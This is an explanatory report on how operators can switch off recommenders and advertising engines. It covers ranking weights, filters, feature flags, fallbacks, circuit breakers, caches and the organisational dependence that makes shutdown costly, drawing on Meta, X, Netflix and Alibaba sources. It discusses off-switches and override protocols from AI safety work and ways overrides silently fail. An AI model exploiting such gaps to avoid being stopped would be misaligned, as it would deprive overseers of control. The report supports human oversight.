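# Switching off recommenders and advertising engines: central off-switches and operational dependence

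## What does it mean to switch off a recommender or an advertising engine?

A recommender is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video on a streaming site or the products on a shop's home page. An advertising engine does a similar job for advertisements. It predicts how people will respond to them, runs an auction for each available slot and spends advertisers' budgets. Both are deployed optimising systems, meaning software in live use that keeps choosing actions to raise a measured score such as clicks, watch time or advertising revenue.

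Engineers can stop a recommender or an advertising engine, and neither system does anything to prevent them. The difficulty is that the organisations running these systems often depend on them too heavily to stop them, or stop them and soon start them again. "Switching off" can also mean different things, because people can intervene at several points between a user opening an app and a page appearing.

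### How a recommender fills a feed

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, describes how one large feed selects and ranks posts. The software first gathers the available posts from accounts the user follows and removes those that break Instagram's rules. A lightweight model cuts the remainder to about 700. Other models then predict whether the user would skip each post, send it to a friend, turn the sound on, or linger. Finally, the system scores about 500 posts for relevance and sorts them by score, with some adjustment to keep a mix of content types.

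The step from predictions to a score is simple arithmetic. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe it for X, formerly Twitter, which published much of its recommendation code in 2023. That version assembled roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed, and a neural network estimated the probability of each kind of reaction. The score was a weighted sum:

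S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is a ranking weight, which sets how much that reaction counts. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose the model gives one post a 2 per cent chance of a reply, 1 per cent of a repost and 10 per cent of a like, and gives another post 0.5, 2 and 30 per cent. On these three reactions, the first post scores 0.33 and the second about 0.24, so the first appears higher, even though the second would probably get three times as many likes.

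Li and Gao treat the predictions as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Instagram partly automates that judgment. People choose a few headline metrics, and Meta engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Baseline and Incremental* that the company uses a statistical search on live traffic to find weights that raise those metrics.

A platform can filter items at more than one point. Instagram removes rule-breaking posts before ranking, while LinkedIn applies further business rules to the list after ranking, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). A platform can also build its restrictions into the ranking score. *Recommended Selves* (2026) distinguishes a core ranking algorithm, which combines predictions of engagement, from the full algorithm, which typically adds estimates of whether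 an item is, for example, clickbait or posted by a fake account.

### How an advertising engine fills a slot

Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, follows a single advertisement through LinkedIn's system. An advertiser sets up a campaign with a budget of $1,000, aimed at machine learning engineers, and wants clicks. When a user opens LinkedIn, the app sends a request for advertisements. The engine checks which campaigns want this user, predicts how likely the user is to click on each one, and works out a bid for each. It then ranks the campaigns, commonly by expected revenue per thousand showings:

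eCPM = bid per click × predicted click rate × 1,000

A campaign that bids $2.00 per click with a predicted click rate of 1 per cent is worth $20 per thousand impressions. One that bids $1.50 with a predicted rate of 2 per cent is worth $30 and wins the slot. The prediction matters as much as the bid, and an engine without its prediction model could not compare the two bids. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the runner-up's in a second-price auction, as *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) explains.

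Advertising engines pace budgets because a campaign's spending would otherwise depend entirely on how many auctions came along. By default, Meta adjusts an advertiser's bid over the day to smooth delivery, according to its developer documentation, *Pacing and Scheduling*. If an advertiser turns pacing off, Meta enters the advertisement into every eligible auction at the full maximum bid, and the budget may run out before the day ends.

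MediaPost's *Meta Discloses 'Andromeda' Ad Retrieval* quotes Meta as saying that the first stage of its ad selection narrows tens of millions of advertisements to a few thousand. The systems must then rank thousands within milliseconds, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026). Nobody can review individual choices at that pace, so anyone who wants to intervene has to act on the system's settings, inputs or rules.

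### Five things that "off" can mean

The closest thing to an agreed vocabulary comes from *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which followed a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It sets out research priorities for the safety of general-purpose AI, such as language models. It defines an off-switch as "a mechanism that allows for the effective shutdown of a system", and override protocols as procedures that replace harmful systems or outputs with safe ones. Two of the difficulties it lists for off-switches also apply well to recommenders and advertising engines: a system may be spread across many machines and components, and something else may have to take over its critical tasks after a shutdown.

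"Override" has to be defined broadly here, as any human action that stops, limits, reverses or replaces what the system would otherwise do. For a feed or an advertising slot, this includes at least five interventions: operators can stop the model, replace it with a fallback, change its objective, block some of its outputs, or let individual users opt out.

Stopping the model could mean stopping any of several models. Meta notes that one system ranks posts from followed accounts in an Instagram feed and other systems supply the advertisements and suggested posts, so engineers could stop the first and leave the others running. Meta's advertising also uses several models. One set summarizes each user's history offline and stores the result, which another set uses to rank advertisements live. If the offline models stopped, the live ranking could presumably continue for a while with increasingly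 outdated summaries. Meta (2025) has also described GEM, a large model whose purpose is to improve the company's other advertising models.

Few operators want an empty page, so when they switch a system off, a simpler process usually takes over as a fallback. The obvious fallback for a social feed is reverse chronological order, which Instagram already offers. Advertising has no fallback so readily available. Chen recounts that in the 1990s advertisers bought space directly from publishers with little data to guide them. A company could in principle sell slots that way again, but it would need prices, contracts and sales staff that an auction business may no longer have.

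Changing the objective changes what the system optimizes for but leaves everything running. In August 2026 X published ranking weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. If the same cut is applied to the two posts above and the other weights stay the same, the first post's score drops to 0.16 and the second, at about 0.20, ranks above it, even though the predictions are unchanged. Changing the weights can still fail to have the intended effect. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and simulated the spread of posts from the 2024 US election. Re-tuning the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. A rule that held back amplification until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow the gap. This was a simulation rather than a trial on X, but it is a reason not to assume that lowering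 a weight reduces harm.

Blocking outputs is narrower still, because the operator bars only certain posts, products or advertisements and the system optimises over whatever remains. Google's *The ad auction* lists disapproved advertisements among those the search auction ignores before it ranks the rest. A block suits a harm that someone can name in advance, but does little about one that comes from the ordering as a whole.

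An individual opt-out changes the page for one person. An Instagram user who taps "Following" sees posts from followed accounts, newest first, while the recommender goes on ranking for everybody else. Similarly, when an advertiser turns off pacing, Meta's predictions and auctions continue as before. Opt-outs matter to the people who use them, but they provide very little evidence about whether the company could operate without the system.

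### The switch and the organisation around it

A central off-switch is one control, held by one authority, that stops the whole system. Operational dependence means that teams, customers and other software need the system's output to do their own work. A company can have a switch that works perfectly and still depend heavily on the system.

An online shop might install a recommender to choose the products on its home page. At first, the shop can switch it off and show a list of bestsellers instead, losing only some sales. But the recommender's output is useful, and other departments start to use it. Amazon reached this stage early. In *Amazon.com Recommendations*, their 2003 account of the company's method, Linden, Smith and York described a store that changed radically with each customer's interests, and reported that many of Amazon's email campaigns also used the recommendations.

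Switching off a recommender also affects stock, because recommendations influence what people buy and therefore what a shop must order. In the mathematical model in *Closing the Loop* (2025), the recommendation policy influences demand in each period, the platform reviews its stock and reorders, and the goods arrive after a fixed delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Solving Management Problems* (2024) similarly models recommendations as shaping the demand that the inventory system faces. Both models are theoretical, but the delay matters to anyone deciding when to switch off a recommender. Suppose the recommender has been promoting a heater, which sells 1,000 a week instead of 300, and deliveries take four weeks. When the shop turns the recommender off, 4,000 heaters are already on their way. Customers buy 1,200 over those four weeks, and the other 2,800 sit in the warehouse.

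Retailers also sell suppliers prominent placement. Chen gives the example of the books marked "Sponsored" at the top of an Amazon search. If the imaginary shop charges suppliers for places in its recommendations, it fails to deliver something it has sold when it turns the recommender off.

One engineer can still switch the system off, just as on the first day, but doing so now leaves the email team without a product list, the buyers with a faulty forecast and the accounts department with refunds to pay. Gentler interventions are less disruptive. Blocking one dangerous product preserves most of the stock plan and nearly all the supplier fees, which helps explain why a company might choose a block even when the problem is the system's objective.

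### When an override is effective

An override is effective if people can use it in time, with consequences they will accept, and if it stays in force. This requires that someone notices the harm, someone has the authority to act, a mechanism works in time, and the organisation can tolerate the consequences long enough to keep the override in place. If any one of these conditions is not met, the override fails. The list is a way of organising the evidence and does not come from a standard or study.

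Harm is hard to notice because, unlike the score that the system raises, it often isn't visible at once. Li and Gao faced this problem when they had to decide what to count as misinformation. A new post gets likes within minutes, but nobody has yet ruled on whether it is true when a recommender first handles it, so Li and Gao relied on the credibility of the websites it linked to.

The software works across departments, but managers tend to have authority only within their own. In the shop, the head of the recommendation team can stop the model but has no say over purchase orders or supplier contracts. The managers who control those may never have seen the model's ranking weights.

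Of the four conditions, the mechanism gets the most attention in *The Singapore Consensus*, where Song and colleagues say the main challenge is building reliable off-switches and integrating them. For recommenders, the mechanism is often the easiest condition to meet. Engineering controls vary, but at Instagram, Chen and colleagues report, a new term in the scoring formula is a configuration change that "ships in hours and reverts as fast". A few hours is quick for a company but a long time for advertising software that processes millions of candidates a second.

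The same ease makes the last condition harder to meet. If engineers can make a change in an afternoon, they can undo it just as quickly, and the pressure to do so starts when the costs arrive. For the shop, that could be in the second week, when the heaters are still coming in and the first suppliers are asking for their money back.

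## What controls do operators have, and how do they work?

Most of an operator's controls over a recommender are numbers and lists in configuration files. Engineers adjust them for ordinary reasons all the time. The Knight First Amendment Institute, explaining Twitter's 2023 ranking formula, noted that platforms change their weights frequently. The same settings can serve as overrides. From the narrowest to the broadest, with the advertising controls at the end, they are:

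| Control | Who typically uses it | How fast it acts | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Ranking engineers | Minutes to hours | Everything; only the order changes |
| Demotion of a class of content | Ranking and policy staff | Minutes, once posts carry a label | Everything; labelled posts sink |
| Filter | Policy staff and engineers | Minutes, once posts carry a label | Ranking of whatever is left |
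| Limit on resharing | Product managers | Minutes, or longer if the app needs an update | Ranking and posting |
| Feature flag | Engineers on the product | Seconds, after testing | All other features |
| Return to an earlier model | The model's engineers | Seconds to hours | Personalised ranking, by the old model |
| Fallback ranking | Software, or engineers on call | Milliseconds to seconds | The page, the advertisements, the logs |
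| Full stop | Senior managers | Minutes, plus the life of any stored lists | The rest of the site |
| Campaign pause or spending cap | The advertiser | Once the ad servers have the new setting | Every other campaign |
| Advertiser ban | The platform's enforcement staff | The same, after any review | Auctions among the other advertisers |

Facebook's break-glass measures, its temporary emergency changes to ranking or product rules, drew on several of these at once.

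### Weights, demotions and filters

Weights, demotions and filters can all be parts of one formula. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout common to large recommenders, including those behind Instagram Reels and Facebook Video. A "control layer" adds an adjustment to the weighted sum of predicted reactions. A negative adjustment demotes an item, and an adjustment of minus infinity filters it out, because no prediction can outweigh it. One rule in the paper spaces out similar videos by subtracting a fixed amount from a video's score if it directly follows another of the same category, or 37 per cent of that amount if there is one video between them.

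Changing the weights can reorder a feed completely. Suppose a feed has three posts to rank, and the model has predicted how likely the user is to click on, comment on or report each one. The first set of weights is 1 for a click, 10 for a comment and −20 for a report. The second is 1, 3 and −100.

| Post | Click | Comment | Report | Score, first weights | Score, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
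| Election argument | 10% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| Friend's photo | 12% | 3% | 0.05% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Recipe | 30% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Under the first weights, the election argument scores 0.10 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.60 and ranks first. Under the second, it scores 0.10 + 0.18 − 0.50 = −0.22 and ranks last, while the recipe moves from last to first. The model is still running and its predictions are the same. In a real feed, with thousands of posts for a few dozen places, the argument would probably not be shown.

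The new weights work only if the model predicts reports accurately. If it had predicted a 0.02 per cent chance of a report on the election argument instead of 0.5 per cent, the post would have scored 0.26 under the second weights and come top again. Such a mistake is likely with a new kind of harmful post, because users haven't yet reported many examples for the model to learn from.

X's published code contains an example of a heavy negative weight. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the 2026 version, the model makes about sixty predictions per post, and a report has a weight of −234 against 0.5 for a like. The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will react, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, and a 0.01 per cent chance of one lowers a post's score by 0.023, about as much as a 5 per cent chance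 of a like raises it.

X then adjusts the total in several ways. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 per cent, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. The discount on reposts mildly limits resharing. Stricter limits cap how many people or groups a user can forward something to, as WhatsApp does, or remove the share button from certain posts. These stricter limits restrict what users can do, so they work even in an app without a recommender.

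X filters posts after ranking them. The software picks 50 posts but shows only 35, which leaves spares for when a visibility rule drops a post or puts it behind a warning. Posts from followed accounts skip 26 of the visibility checks. The code also contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations and treats posts from followed accounts differently. A post that X has filtered out of recommendations can therefore still reach the author's followers.

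### Feature flags

A feature flag is a condition in a program that lets engineers turn part of it on or off without installing a new version. Twitter called its flags "deciders". Facebook's were part of a tool named Gatekeeper, which the company's engineers described in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015). When someone loaded a page, Gatekeeper checked a list of conditions, such as the user's country or whether the user worked for Facebook, and then turned the feature on for a chosen percentage of matching users. Engineers could raise that percentage step by step, or return it to zero at once if something went wrong.

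Thousands of engineers could change Facebook's configuration, subject to a colleague's review and automatic checks. A change spent about ten minutes in "canary" testing on a small group of servers, then took roughly 15 seconds to reach hundreds of thousands of machines. Joe Romano, interviewed with fellow engineer Ishwari Aghav in Meta's *Configurations* (2026), says a setting now often reaches every server within five seconds. Most of the time still goes to testing, which takes 20 to 25 minutes on the quick route and a couple of hours on the slow one.

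Reversing a setting is also much faster than reversing code. Romano recalls a faulty configuration change that had spread to four regions and was causing errors on Instagram. His colleagues could undo it in seconds. If the fault had been in a new version of the Instagram software, they would have had to install a corrected version in all four regions. For this reason, Meta is exploring whether to put every code change behind a setting.

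Some features of these tools can hinder a deliberate override. Facebook's canary test could reject a change if users on the test servers clicked noticeably less than users elsewhere. This is a sensible way to catch accidents, but an engineer who lowers the ranking of popular and harmful posts may also reduce clicks, and would presumably have to get the test waived. Some Meta services read certain settings only when they start up, so a new value has no effect until someone restarts them. If Facebook's configuration tools failed completely, each server kept using the last settings it had stored. This kept the site running, but a server cut off from the tools would also miss an instruction to stop.

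### Going back to an earlier model

Engineers can replace a model that causes problems with the previous one, which is easier if they kept the old model in working order. Srinivas and colleagues designed their newer ranking method to sit on top of the older one, so that turning it off restores the previous system exactly and is "a switch rather than a migration". They warn that a company that replaces its whole ranking system loses this option, because there may no longer be a separate part to disable.

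Stored data complicates a return to an older version of a model. Many recommenders compute facts about users in advance and save them in a form that only one version of the model can read. In the system described in *TGR* (2026), publishing a new version marks incompatible records as out of date, and the software rebuilds them gradually, partly in a daily batch. Returning to an old version might well require the same rebuilding. Even routine updates can cause problems. *Memory Layer* (2026) reports that a recommender's hourly updates used to overwrite recent information about items with older information, and that recommendations became measurably less fresh each time.

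A shortage of hardware can also make it hard to return to an older model. *OmniPreRank* (Kou, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a new model in Alibaba's advertising system that does the work of two older ones with 36.7 per cent fewer machines. Going back to the old pair at the same traffic would take 58 per cent more machines than the new model uses. If Alibaba is now using the spare machines for something else, it can't return to the old models without finding more capacity.

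### Fallbacks and full stops

Dice's *Netflix Gives Data Center Tools to Fail* (2012) reported that when a service failed, Netflix would temporarily give up features such as personalisation to keep films playing. Netflix engineers Janardanan, Wobbe and Veeraraghavan (2015) later described how this worked for the software that assembles the home page. If the latest personalised page wasn't available, users got an older personalised one or a page that was the same for everyone. Some rows, such as a user's list of saved titles, had no substitute and stayed empty.

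Fallbacks need testing because they run rarely and under bad conditions. When Janardanan and colleagues deliberately cut connections, they found one title displayed with another's artwork and a PlayStation app that froze when a user tried to save a film. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes a platform Netflix later built to run such experiments automatically on the live service. In InfoQ's *Haley Tucker on Responding to Failures in Playback Features at Netflix* (2016), the Netflix engineer Haley Tucker warned that a fallback that does too much work can cause further failures. A fallback designed for a few failed requests may be overloaded when it has to serve everybody.

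A fallback that serves stored recommendations may also be designed to last minutes rather than days. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) measured how much worse stored recommendations become with age. On one task, a standard measure of how high the right item ranks fell by 31 per cent after 24 hours and 41 per cent after 48. On another task, the drop never exceeded 4 per cent. An operator planning a long shutdown would want to know how quickly its own stored recommendations get worse.

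To stop a recommender completely, engineers have to close every route by which its output reaches users, including the live feed, stored lists, emails and notifications. Trading firms have kill functions that cancel all of an algorithm's orders at once, but a recommender has more outlets. Facebook's 2015 system had some of the necessary controls. One emergency setting moved traffic away from a whole region, and another disabled features that used a lot of computing power. Facebook used these settings to keep the site up, and stopping its ranking for any other reason would have needed someone with authority over all the products involved.

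### What happens to one request when the ranking model is off

Suppose engineers at a video site take the ranking service offline, and then someone opens the app. The site's server looks up the user's stored data and sends the ranking service a request with a time limit. The limit is two seconds in the sample code in *Resilience and Fallbacks*, documentation from Froomle, a company that sells recommendation software. When no answer arrives in time, the server logs a warning and uses the fallback.

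The next few users also have to wait, until a "circuit breaker" opens. This software counts failed calls and stops making calls when too many fail. Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker* documents one built by Netflix, which by default opens after more than 20 requests in ten seconds if more than half have failed. Servers then go straight to the fallback. If the engineers had used a feature flag to bypass the ranking service, nobody would have had to wait.

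In Froomle's sample code, the fallback is a list that the site cached earlier. Froomle warns in its documentation that the cache can fail too, and suggests a list chosen by editors, or an empty space, as the next resort. But the cached list came from the model that the engineers have just stopped. X's feed also stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so a user who refreshes two minutes after a shutdown could still see posts in an order that the model chose. To stop the model's influence at once, engineers would have to clear the caches as well.

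A shutdown can also affect later models, because recommenders learn from logs of what users were shown and how they responded. If the fallback shows everyone the same 20 popular videos, almost all the logged views will be of those 20. A model trained on that log could overestimate their popularity and would have little data on videos uploaded during the shutdown. Engineers can mark the fallback requests and leave them out of training, but then they lose those days of data. At Alibaba, Kou and colleagues trained their model on 14 days of records from a later ranking stage. If that stage were off for a week, half of the next 14-day batch would be missing.

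A platform could avoid the gap by leaving the model running in the background. In one test, Srinivas and colleagues logged both the list their new method produced for each request and the list the old method would have produced. During a shutdown, an operator could similarly show users the fallback and record what the model would have chosen. The operator could then compare the two, but would have no click data for items that nobody saw.

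Finally, the ranking service may come back on automatically. Netflix's circuit breaker sends a failed service occasional test queries and restores it once it responds. This is useful after a crash, but engineers who have stopped a model because it does harm need a separate setting that keeps it off.

### Stopping advertisements

Advertisers hold some of the controls over an advertising engine. An advertiser can pause a campaign, which removes it from later auctions immediately, or cap its spending, which removes it once the money runs out. These controls protect the advertiser's budget but make little difference to the people who see the advertisements, because another advertiser's fills the slot. The platform's staff can also ban an advertiser, which removes all its campaigns, or make a suspect advertiser pay more through what Meta calls penalty bids.

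Stopping the engine's models is harder. Alibaba's system needs predictions even to set bids, because software calculates them from the predicted value of what the user might buy.

Alibaba does have a fallback for part of the process. A quick calculation cuts up to 16,000 advertisements to 2,000, and a more thorough one cuts those to 400 for the final stages. This must all happen within 50 milliseconds. If the thorough scores for a group of advertisements don't arrive in time, the engine uses the quick ones. In a week-long test on live traffic, the quick calculation alone earned 1.29 per cent more per thousand impressions than Alibaba's previous system, and the two together earned 2.14 per cent more. Switching off the thorough calculation would therefore cost less than 1 per cent of revenue. The loss would be small because another optimising model takes over, so the switch-off would do little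 about a harm caused by the optimising.

### A demotion that stopped working

In March 2022 The Verge revealed, from an internal report, that one of Facebook's demotions had been failing for months. According to an extract in the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, engineers first noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021 but couldn't find the cause. Facebook was supposed to reduce the reach of posts that outside fact-checkers had found dubious, but it was spreading them further, increasing their views by as much as 30 per cent worldwide. The surge died down after a few weeks, then kept returning until the engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. A Protocol article held in the AI Incident Database, *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), dates the fault to 2019,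 about two years before anyone noticed its effects.

Meta disputed how much the fault mattered. According to the internal report, it had exposed as many as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Meta acknowledged problems with demotion on five occasions but said they coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal measures and had no meaningful long-term effect. Its spokesman Joe Osborne added, in Arab News' *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook*, that the fault affected very few views, because most posts are not eligible for demotion, and that other safeguards had stayed on. The two accounts may be compatible, since half of all views could have passed through the faulty software while only a few of them involved a post that it should have demoted. Neither gives the number of affected views, which an outsider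 would need to judge the harm.

Engineers usually trace a fault by going through recent changes. Aghav says Meta used to take eight to ten hours to check a batch of a few hundred, and that AI now helps by picking out the changes most likely to be responsible. This method is of little use for finding an error that dates from 2019 and appears only occasionally. Automatic checks for crashes and falling click rates might not help either, since a surge of misinformation need not cause either one. A more direct check would be to keep comparing the views of demoted posts with those of similar posts that Facebook had not demoted, for as long as the demotion is in force.

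### When the people in the loop make mistakes

Facebook's demotion also relied on people, because fact-checkers had to judge a post before the software could demote it. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, argue that this kind of human oversight can spread failures as well as catch them. They describe "cascades", in which several apparently trivial errors build into a serious one. The people overseeing a recommender often check the data it will learn from, so their mistakes can affect every later stage.

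Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks posts about a local protest as spam. A filter then hides most of them, so hardly anyone clicks on them. The next version of the model is trained on those click records and predicts that users have little interest in the subject. If someone later corrects the reviewer's mistake and lifts the filter, the posts will still rank low.

Kennedy and colleagues argue for a position and report no experiment of their own. They cite research in which human overseers of automated decisions acted correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals ahead of principles of responsible AI. That research wasn't about recommenders, so the figure may not apply here. Kennedy and colleagues also cite a more relevant review of Meta's effects in Israel and Palestine. It found that the company automatically detected potentially rule-breaking posts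 in Arabic at much higher rates than in Hebrew, probably because it had software to recognise hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Any filter or demotion based on that software would have affected Arabic speakers more, however carefully staff applied it.

They also point out that oversight often comes too late. Teachers whose pupils use "adaptive" learning software can rarely watch its recommendations as they appear, and usually learn of them from a dashboard or summary report after the pupil has done the lesson.

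## How does an organisation come to depend on the system?

An organisation usually comes to depend on a recommender or advertising engine one team at a time. The people who decide to connect each team have little reason to ask how the whole organisation would manage if the system stopped.

### Programs that use the output

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on the authors' experience at Google to describe how other software comes to depend on a model. Technical debt is a programmer's term for the extra work that shortcuts taken now will create later. One source of it is the "undeclared consumer", a program that uses a model's predictions without the knowledge of the model's owners. For example, a model might save its predictions to a log that any engineer in the company can read, and someone on another team might write a program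 that uses them. Any later change to the model can then affect that program, even if the change makes the model more accurate. Turning the model off could break the program altogether, and the engineer who does so won't know whom to warn.

Sculley and colleagues also warn about models that correct other models. Suppose a shop has a recommender for Britain and wants one for France. Training a small model to adjust the British predictions is quicker than building a new recommender. If the British model predicts that 8 per cent of French customers will click on a raincoat and only 5 per cent do, the small model learns to subtract 3 points. Later, the British team improves its model, which now predicts 6 per cent. The French site still subtracts 3 points and predicts 3 per cent, so improving the British model has made the French predictions worse. The British team now has a reason to leave its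 model alone, and the shop can't switch that model off without losing the French one too.

Removing part of a model's input can be just as awkward. A model combines its inputs, so changing one alters how much it relies on the others. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the shop stops giving customers' locations to its recommender, the retrained model may rely more on language settings and delivery times, which partly reveal where people live. Managers who ordered the change to protect privacy might get less protection than they expected.

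Large companies now deliberately share the output of their models between systems, and on a much bigger scale. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li told investors that a large language model analyses every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram for qualities such as topic and tone. Meta can pass the results to its ranking software and to the software that enforces its content rules. If the analysis turned out to be biased and engineers wanted to stop the model, they might have to weaken enforcement of those rules too.

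Li also said that Meta was developing models to recommend both ordinary posts and advertisements, which would make it harder for engineers to stop one kind of recommendation without stopping the other. But Meta (2025) had reported that combining separate advertising models into simpler, more general ones improved performance and efficiency, and fewer models presumably mean fewer connections to track.

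### Tracing the data

Data can spread through a company much as predictions do. In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote a memo, and the technology site Motherboard published extracts from it the following year. The engineers compared the company's handling of user data to pouring a bottle of ink into a lake, and asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" They wrote that they lacked adequate control over how Facebook's systems used data, so the company couldn't confidently promise to keep a given kind of data out of a given use. European regulators expect such promises, and under the EU's data protection law, a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one.

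Users gave Facebook their phone numbers to secure their accounts, and the company also used the numbers for friend suggestions and advertising until Gizmodo and academic researchers exposed the practice. An order to stop such a use works only if the company knows everywhere the data has gone.

A Facebook spokesperson told Motherboard that the memo left out the company's "extensive processes and controls" for complying with privacy law, and that it was inaccurate to treat the memo as proof of a breach. The engineers had reason to describe the problem starkly because they were asking for a change of approach, and Facebook had reason to play it down because it faced possible fines. Even so, two employees whom Facebook made available for an interview conceded much of what the engineers had written. They accepted that the company didn't have technical control over every piece of data, but said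 it had some controls, such as a marker that stays with data after a user opts out of its use for advertising.

The engineers also described Basic Ads, a planned product that would let users withdraw almost all of their data from the advertising systems. They wrote that it needed to be ready for Europe by January 2022, but Facebook hadn't launched it when Motherboard published its report. Facebook declined to comment on the product, so the delay may have had commercial as well as technical causes.

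Meta has since built tools to trace its data. Meta (2025) explained that it first had to catalogue millions of data tables, models and other assets, which took several years. One tool reads the company's code to work out where data could go, including some routes that never run. Another checks a sample of live requests for matching data. If a user of Facebook Dating enters "Buddhist" as their religion and the same word turns up in a log, the tool records a match. If the log contains only the number of religions the user listed, there is no match, and a person may have to judge whether the data moved. Meta at first asked every system's owners to supply this information, but progress was slow, so it built the tracking into shared software libraries.

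Sculley and colleagues noted in 2015 that tools for tracing data were far less common than tools for tracing code. Meta's work suggests that a large company can now find many of its undeclared consumers if it starts looking years before it needs to know who they are.

### Why the cost of stopping outgrows the number of connections

A dependency graph is a diagram of which teams and programs rely on which others. For the imaginary online shop, it would show five teams that now use the recommender. Each team saves £500 a week by using the recommender's output instead of compiling a list of products, and each tested a fallback before connecting.

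All five fallbacks need current figures on what is selling in each category. The recommender normally produces these as a by-product. When it is off, the shop's only data analyst has to compile them by hand, in a different form for each team, and each version takes a day. A team loses £2,000 for every day it waits.

When a team tests its fallback alone, it waits one day and loses £2,000. A saving of £26,000 a year easily justifies that risk. But in a real shutdown all the teams need the analyst at once, so one team waits a day, another two, and the last five.

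| Team, in order of connecting | Fallback | Total loss that separate tests predict | Total loss in a real shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | Bestsellers | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Email | Bestsellers in each customer's favourite category | £4,000 | £6,000 |
| Buying | Forecasts from recent sales | £6,000 | £12,000 |
| Supplier sales | Fixed-price places in each category | £8,000 | £20,000 |
| Discounts | Price cuts on slow sellers | £10,000 | £30,000 |

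With n teams, the separate tests predict a total loss of £2,000 × n, but the real loss is £2,000 × n(n + 1)/2. Going from one team to five multiplies the number of connections by five and the cost of stopping by fifteen. If each team had its own analyst, the cost would rise only fivefold, so the extra growth comes entirely from the fallbacks sharing one analyst.

None of the teams made a bad decision, since together they save £130,000 a year, which is worth an occasional loss of £30,000. But a manager who suspects that the recommender is doing harm, and wants to switch it off during an investigation, now has to justify a loss of £30,000 instead of £2,000. The loss could be higher if a sixth team has been reading the recommender's logs without telling anyone, because that team would have no fallback.

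The fallbacks are also weak because they rely on sales figures that reflect the recommender's past choices. If the recommender had been promoting heaters, heaters would be near the top of the bestseller list, and the shop would keep promoting them for a while after the shutdown.

### Losing the skills to take over

Some fallbacks rely on people who remember how to do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. These people get worse at the task because they rarely do it, yet they have to step in when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, which later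 operators would not have done. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

In a recent medical study, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed in the meantime, and examining patients isn't much like running a feed. But the drop came within months, which is faster than one might expect if skills faded only as staff retired.

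At a platform, the comparable skill is judging whether a change to the ranking has made the feed better or worse. Li told investors that AI agents at Meta now help evaluate content quality, detect trends and test ranking changes. This presumably saves engineers a lot of time, but it may also give them less practice at the tasks that teach them how a feed behaves. To keep those skills, a company would have to make time for people to do some of the work themselves.

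### Advertisers hand over their decisions

Advertisers outside the company come to depend on the system as well. In a manual Facebook campaign, an advertiser chooses who sees its advertisements and where they appear, divides the budget, and produces the pictures and text. Meta's Advantage+ products take over much of this work. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the suite combines decisions on audience, placement and budget in a single process that AI manages. Other Meta tools generate images. Google's Performance Max, introduced in 2021, works similarly. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some creative material, and Google's software sets the bids, finds the audience, combines the material into advertisements and places them across Search, YouTube, Gmail and Google's other services.

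In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that its fully automated advertising tools were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $60 billion. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was above $75 billion, nearly a third of the company's advertising revenue. The tools' share of Meta's total revenue rose only from about 29 to 31 per cent, because total revenue was growing almost as fast. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of the creative tools, and the number of advertisers using the image generator more than doubled in a single quarter.

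Li gave the example of Underneat, an Indian online clothing brand that used to set up each campaign by hand. After it adopted Advantage+ for audiences, placements and budgets, customers' purchases rose by 13 per cent. Meta chose this example to impress investors, so a typical advertiser may gain less. If Underneat went back to manual campaigns, it would risk losing those extra sales, and its staff would have to relearn which audiences and placements suited its products. Some of what they once learned from their own campaigns now goes into Meta's models, which Underneat can't take elsewhere.

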